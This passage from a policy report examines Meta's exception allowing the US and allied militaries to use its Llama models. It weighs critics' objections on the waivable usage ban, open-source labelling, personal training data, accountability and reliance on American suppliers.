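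Engineers in Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division used Llama to create a "virtual subject-matter expert" on the Joint Simulation Environment, a US government system for flight simulation. They asked it how the system worked and used it to write compatible code faster in areas where they had little experience. Meta wrote that this supported training for the US Air Force, the Navy and "international pilots", though the pilots train in the simulator and were not the ones using Llama.

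Kaplan also mentioned a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, intended to show how AI and virtual and augmented reality could speed up routine repairs, but he gave no results.

### Use by the four allies

There is much less evidence from the other Five Eyes countries. Scale announced Defense Llama only for American government environments, so the most prominent military version of Llama was not available to those countries.

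New Zealand provides the one clear record of a defence force using Llama. In a December 2025 response to an Official Information Act request (OIA-2025-5581), the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) listed "Meta Llama2" among nine AI tools it used "in a restricted capacity for research purposes", in data processing, sensor processing and modelling. Researchers could give generative tools only unclassified, non-sensitive information that was public or eligible for release. The force withheld all further detail about the research. Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only AI tool it had approved for all staff.

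This does not show that New Zealand relied on Meta's exception. The letter does not mention the exception, and Llama 2 had been available since July 2023, so the research may have begun before November 2024. The research is also very different from the classified, fine-tuned systems that Kaplan described.

British plans came closer to those systems. In July 2025 the government announced a fellowship, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, that would place AI specialists in government for a year. The UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* said that fellows would use open models "like Meta's Llama 3.5", a version that Meta never released. Both that announcement and Kaplan's *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK’s Best AI Talent* (2025) suggested secure translation for national security as a possible project. When the fellows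 started in January 2026, the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* promised tools for defence and national-security teams that would run offline or on secured networks. It didn't name Llama, and the fellows may have chosen another model.

British defence bodies were already using or studying language models. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement arm, has a chatbot on the ministry's own cloud that helps staff find compliance rules. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, has tested ways to summarise the output of war games, which it described in *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*. No evidence has emerged that either project uses Llama.

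No Canadian defence use of Llama has come to light. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, obtained a government memo about work between the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, and Cohere, a Toronto AI company. According to the memo, clients can run Cohere's models on their own premises, disconnected from the original. Cohere, a domestic supplier, therefore offers much of what Kaplan offered with Llama. The agency told The Logic that it does not comment on its contracts, so it could also be using Llama without the public knowing.

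No Australian defence use of Llama has come to light either. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers every kind of AI, including frontier models, across the armed forces and two of the country's intelligence agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications, follows its own ethical rules for AI.

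## What did critics object to, and do the objections hold?

### A rule that Meta can waive

Clegg opened Llama models to American agencies three days after Reuters reported Meta's complaint that Chinese military use of the same models was unauthorised. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that this showed how "fluid" many of the guardrails around such models are. Politics may also change them, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta Opens Its AI Models for the (U.S.) Military* quotes Brooks's view that the 2024 US election could "reset the conversation in unusual ways".

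Assaad (2024), an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. It did not, because the policy is a promise that users make to Meta, and Meta, as the licensor, can release some of them from it without breaking any promise of its own.

The objection is stronger when applied to how companies present these policies to governments. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's Stanford survey of 30 developers, notes that Meta and six other companies shared their measures against misuse at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Many of those documents cited acceptable use policies. These policies are weaker safety measures if a company can exempt customers of its choice.

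Klyman also warned that a developer could sign a private contract with an arms manufacturer while regulators and the public still believed that the published policy described how people used the model. Meta avoided the worst of this by announcing the exception, but it didn't publish the terms, and anyone who reads only the Llama 4 policy would still conclude that no army may use the model. Clegg called the contractors' work "responsible and ethical" without naming any test that a government had to pass.

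Brooks sensibly added that safety "depends on layers of mitigation". Meta acted within its rights, but because Meta can waive the ban, governments shouldn't treat the ban as much of a safeguard.

### A ban that only the law-abiding obey

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and a laboratory that ignores a termination notice still has a working copy. Meta asks people to report violations by email. Klyman doubted that many people would ever be paid to enforce such terms.

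Michael McCaul answered the ChatBIT story with the ENFORCE Act, his export-control bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department could already stop exports of advanced chips but lacked clear authority over the AI systems built with them. The bill would allow, but not oblige, the department to require licences for exporting certain AI systems. It would also let the department regulate Americans' work with foreign laboratories, for example by requiring security checks before an American company collaborated with a laboratory linked to China's military.

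By McCaul's own account, the bill would not have covered Llama. When his committee approved it 43 to 3 in May 2024, he said it allowed controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). The collaboration rules would not have covered ChatBIT either, because its developers needed only a copy of the weights, not Meta's help. A stricter law could stop American companies from releasing new weights but could not retrieve weights already released.

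Some critics of military AI doubt that withholding weights would achieve much either. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the AI Now Institute and the president of the messaging service Signal, points out that an adversary can query a closed model and train a copy on its answers. But this takes far more work than downloading the weights.

Meta answered the ChatBIT story by calling one outdated model irrelevant to the competition with China. Meta was disputing the importance of the breach, and did not address the weakness of the ban. Its answer was also hard to reconcile with Clegg's claim, days later, that Llama would strengthen American security. Meta could say that American agencies would use newer versions and add their own secret data. But Chinese researchers could download those versions too, so any American advantage had to come from the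 data, the engineering and the contractors.

The ban still had some effect. Klyman argued that use restrictions can deter people even without enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. A large defence contractor with a legal department is a good example. Before November 2024, the ban was therefore more likely to restrain allied agencies and their suppliers than the researchers behind ChatBIT. The critics are right that the ban is weak, but this supports the exception, because it lifted the ban for the users most likely to obey it.

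Besides rules, RSIS suggested technical safeguards such as Llama Guard, Meta's program for detecting harmful outputs. But Llama Guard is a separate model, so someone who runs Llama on their own machines can leave it out.

### The open-source label

The Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI shortly before Meta announced the exception. Under that definition, people must be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also release the code, the parameters and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

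Llama fails the first requirement because its licence forbids certain uses. Lifting one prohibition for five governments doesn't change that. A British intelligence agency can use Llama because Meta gave it permission, while a Brazilian agency with the same task would have to ask for it. The exception arguably takes Llama further from the definition, since the same use is now allowed or forbidden depending on the user's country.

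Llama also fails the Initiative's older definition for ordinary software. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises the Llama 3 licences for, among other things, discriminating against users and restricting fields of endeavour. Its claim that the newer licences exclude everyone in the European Union is too broad, since that restriction applies only to multimodal models.

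Meta's best reply, given in its FAQ, is that the licence balances open access with protections against misuse. This may be a good reason to restrict a model, but it isn't a reason to call the result open source. In the same answer, Meta describes the licence as a "bespoke commercial license".

The dispute could have legal consequences. Meyer cited a 2021 paper from the Linux Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, on American export rules for encryption. Open-source encryption software can violate those rules unless its developers publish it without restricting redistribution. If Congress treated AI the same way, Meta would have a strong interest in a definition of "open source" that included Llama.

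The Initiative is right about the use of the term. But Meta could satisfy the first freedom only by dropping the military ban for everyone, including China's armed forces. Critics who want a firmer ban and critics who want a truly open licence therefore want opposite things. Meta did drop the ban for Muse Glimmer, but the Apache licence alone would not satisfy the Initiative, which also requires the training code and information about the data.

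### Users' posts in military models

Assaad was mainly concerned about the public. She wrote that Meta's AI features on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger run on Llama, so people who use them "may inadvertently be contributing to military programs around the world". Her argument combines a claim about what Meta used to train Llama with a claim about what happens when people use it afterwards.

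Meta's statements about training data differ between Llama versions. Scale built Defense Llama on Llama 3. In the model card for Llama 3, the technical description that accompanies the weights, Meta says it trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, and that neither this data nor the fine-tuning data includes "Meta user data".

In September 2024, five months after that release, Meta executive Melinda Claybaugh testified before an Australian Senate committee. Fortune (2024) reported that she first denied, then conceded under pressure, that Meta had trained its AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007. Australian adults had no way to opt out. Evans, in *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007*, also reported that she confirmed the use of public data from Meta's products. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with the Llama 3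 card, unless she was describing models that Meta had not yet released or Meta doesn't count public posts as "user data".

Llama 4 was trained on data from Meta's users. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the model card, in which Meta lists public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with its Meta AI assistant among the training data. Meta gives the same sources for its AI products in general. Assaad's claim about training was unproven for the models available when she wrote, but it became true five months later with Llama 4. It is unclear whether Llama 4 is in military use, because the military projects that have named their version used Llama 3 or an older model.

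Assaad's claim about later use is mostly wrong. She wrote that models such as Llama are "designed to improve over time through a feedback loop" with their users, but Meta's model card describes Llama 3 as a "static model trained on an offline dataset". Its weights stay the same however many people use it, so a caption that someone writes with Meta AI in Sydney doesn't change a copy on an army's server. Data doesn't flow from that copy back to Meta either, since Meta can't see how people use downloaded copies.

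People's use of Meta's apps can still contribute to military software by a slower route. Meta can train its next model on conversations with Meta AI and release the weights, which an army can then download. Any one person's share would be tiny, but Assaad's complaint was about consent, and people who posted holiday photographs in 2010 did not agree to help an intelligence agency.

Khlaaf and colleagues took the concern about personal data further in October 2024, the month before the exception. They argued that debate about AI and security had focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces were already using AI. Commercial models contain personal information from the web and data brokers, and they feared that this could link ordinary people's data to target lists. They cited Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy,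 systems used in Gaza, as warnings, but acknowledged that none of these is a foundation model, the general-purpose type that includes Llama. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. Sarah Myers West, one of Khlaaf's two co-authors, later criticized the Pentagon's use of commercial language models on similar grounds, and the AI Now Institute republished her criticism.

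Critics advised against letting agencies build on commercial models, which Meta's exception allows. Their reasoning about the risk is stronger than their evidence of harm. A language model can repeat some personal details from its training data, but an agency looking for a particular person would more likely give the model its own intercepts and files. The danger to that person would then come mainly from those files and from the model's mistakes.

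Assaad also worried about security. Volunteers who opposed Russia's invasion of Ukraine had altered open-source programs to show anti-war messages or delete files on Russian and Belarusian computers, and she suggested that open AI models would be similarly vulnerable. The comparison is loose, because Meta trains Llama itself and outsiders can't change an agency's stored copy, though an agency that downloads someone else's modified version takes a bigger risk. Her warning that open access exposes how a tool works is stronger, because an enemy who has the same base model can search it for weaknesses in private.

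### Who answers for military use

In both announcements, Meta placed responsibility for lawful use on governments. The Llama 3 licence supports that position, since it provides the model "as is" and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate. RSIS cited Meta's change of policy as a sign that it is difficult to hold companies accountable for military AI.

Jessica Dorsey, who studies automated warfare at Utrecht University's law school, told The Intercept (2024) that consulting Defense Llama on an air strike seemed to bypass planners' legal obligations. She was responding to Scale's faulty advertisement, not to a real operation. Planners who ask a chatbot still have the same duties, but they may be more tempted to skip the work of meeting them.

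Governments can respond that they have their own rules, and Australia's are among the clearest. The Australian Department of Defence requires a named official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for each AI capability at every stage from research to retirement. Officials must document each handover, along with the system's known risks and limits. Under the department's policy, accountability "cannot be transferred to a technology", so an officer could not blame Llama for a bad strike. The policy also implements Australia's commitments under the Political Declaration that Meta invoked.

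Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can all examine the work of Australia's defence department, so the claim that nobody outside the armed forces and their ministry can hold them to account is wrong there. In 2024, the Inspector-General published a preliminary inquiry into intelligence agencies' use of AI.

The policy would be harder to apply to a language model than to simpler software. It requires a traceable relationship between a system's inputs and outputs, and reliable performance in "well-defined use cases". A general chatbot answers almost any question, and even its developers can't fully trace how it reaches an answer. International law requires Australia to review new weapons before use. Under the policy, staff should seek legal advice early when they put AI into a weapon system, but a chatbot that only recommends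 a bomb might not count as part of such a system.

Australian citizens also depend on officials to check for them. The policy doesn't require the department to say publicly which models it uses, and it doesn't cover the Australian Signals Directorate, a likely user of any tool for sorting intercepted messages.

American safeguards may be getting weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians, and that the Trump administration may further weaken earlier rules on AI risk. These concerns are about the Pentagon in general rather than Llama, but Meta relies on governments to police themselves, so its case is only as strong as each country's controls. The objection is therefore too broad as a claim about all five governments, but it is correct about Meta, which accepts no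 responsibility for what they do.

### Dependence on American suppliers

The four allies also face the question of what happens if Washington or an American company cuts off their access. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

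The withdrawal prompted Marcus, a member of the public in New Zealand, to write to the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency. In *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*, Marcus asked for any assessment of New Zealand's reliance on foreign-controlled AI, any correspondence with Five Eyes partners about the withdrawal, and any earlier document that had identified the risk. The Bureau acknowledged the request and promised a response. The questions are good, but they are not evidence that the Bureau used either model.

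An agency that had downloaded Llama could have kept using it after an order of this kind. Anthropic can end access to its hosted models in an afternoon, but an agency running Llama on its own machines doesn't need a connection to the developer. This is the strongest practical argument for the in-house use that Kaplan described.

The protection depends on how the agency runs the model. If it rents Llama through an American cloud service, the US government could order the cloud company to cut off access. A contractor's tool might also fail without its supplier's updates and support. An agency that runs everything itself still needs new graphics processors and Meta's permission to use Llama for military work. Meta consults the US government about which countries to admit.

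Downloading a model also doesn't keep it up to date. Anthropic's customers lost their best tools for less than three weeks, but an agency cut off from new American models would be left with its old Llama indefinitely while other countries moved on to better ones. It could switch to an open model from elsewhere, but many of the strongest are Chinese, and an intelligence agency may not want to build on those. Working with a domestic supplier, as Canada does with Cohere, is another way to reduce the risk.
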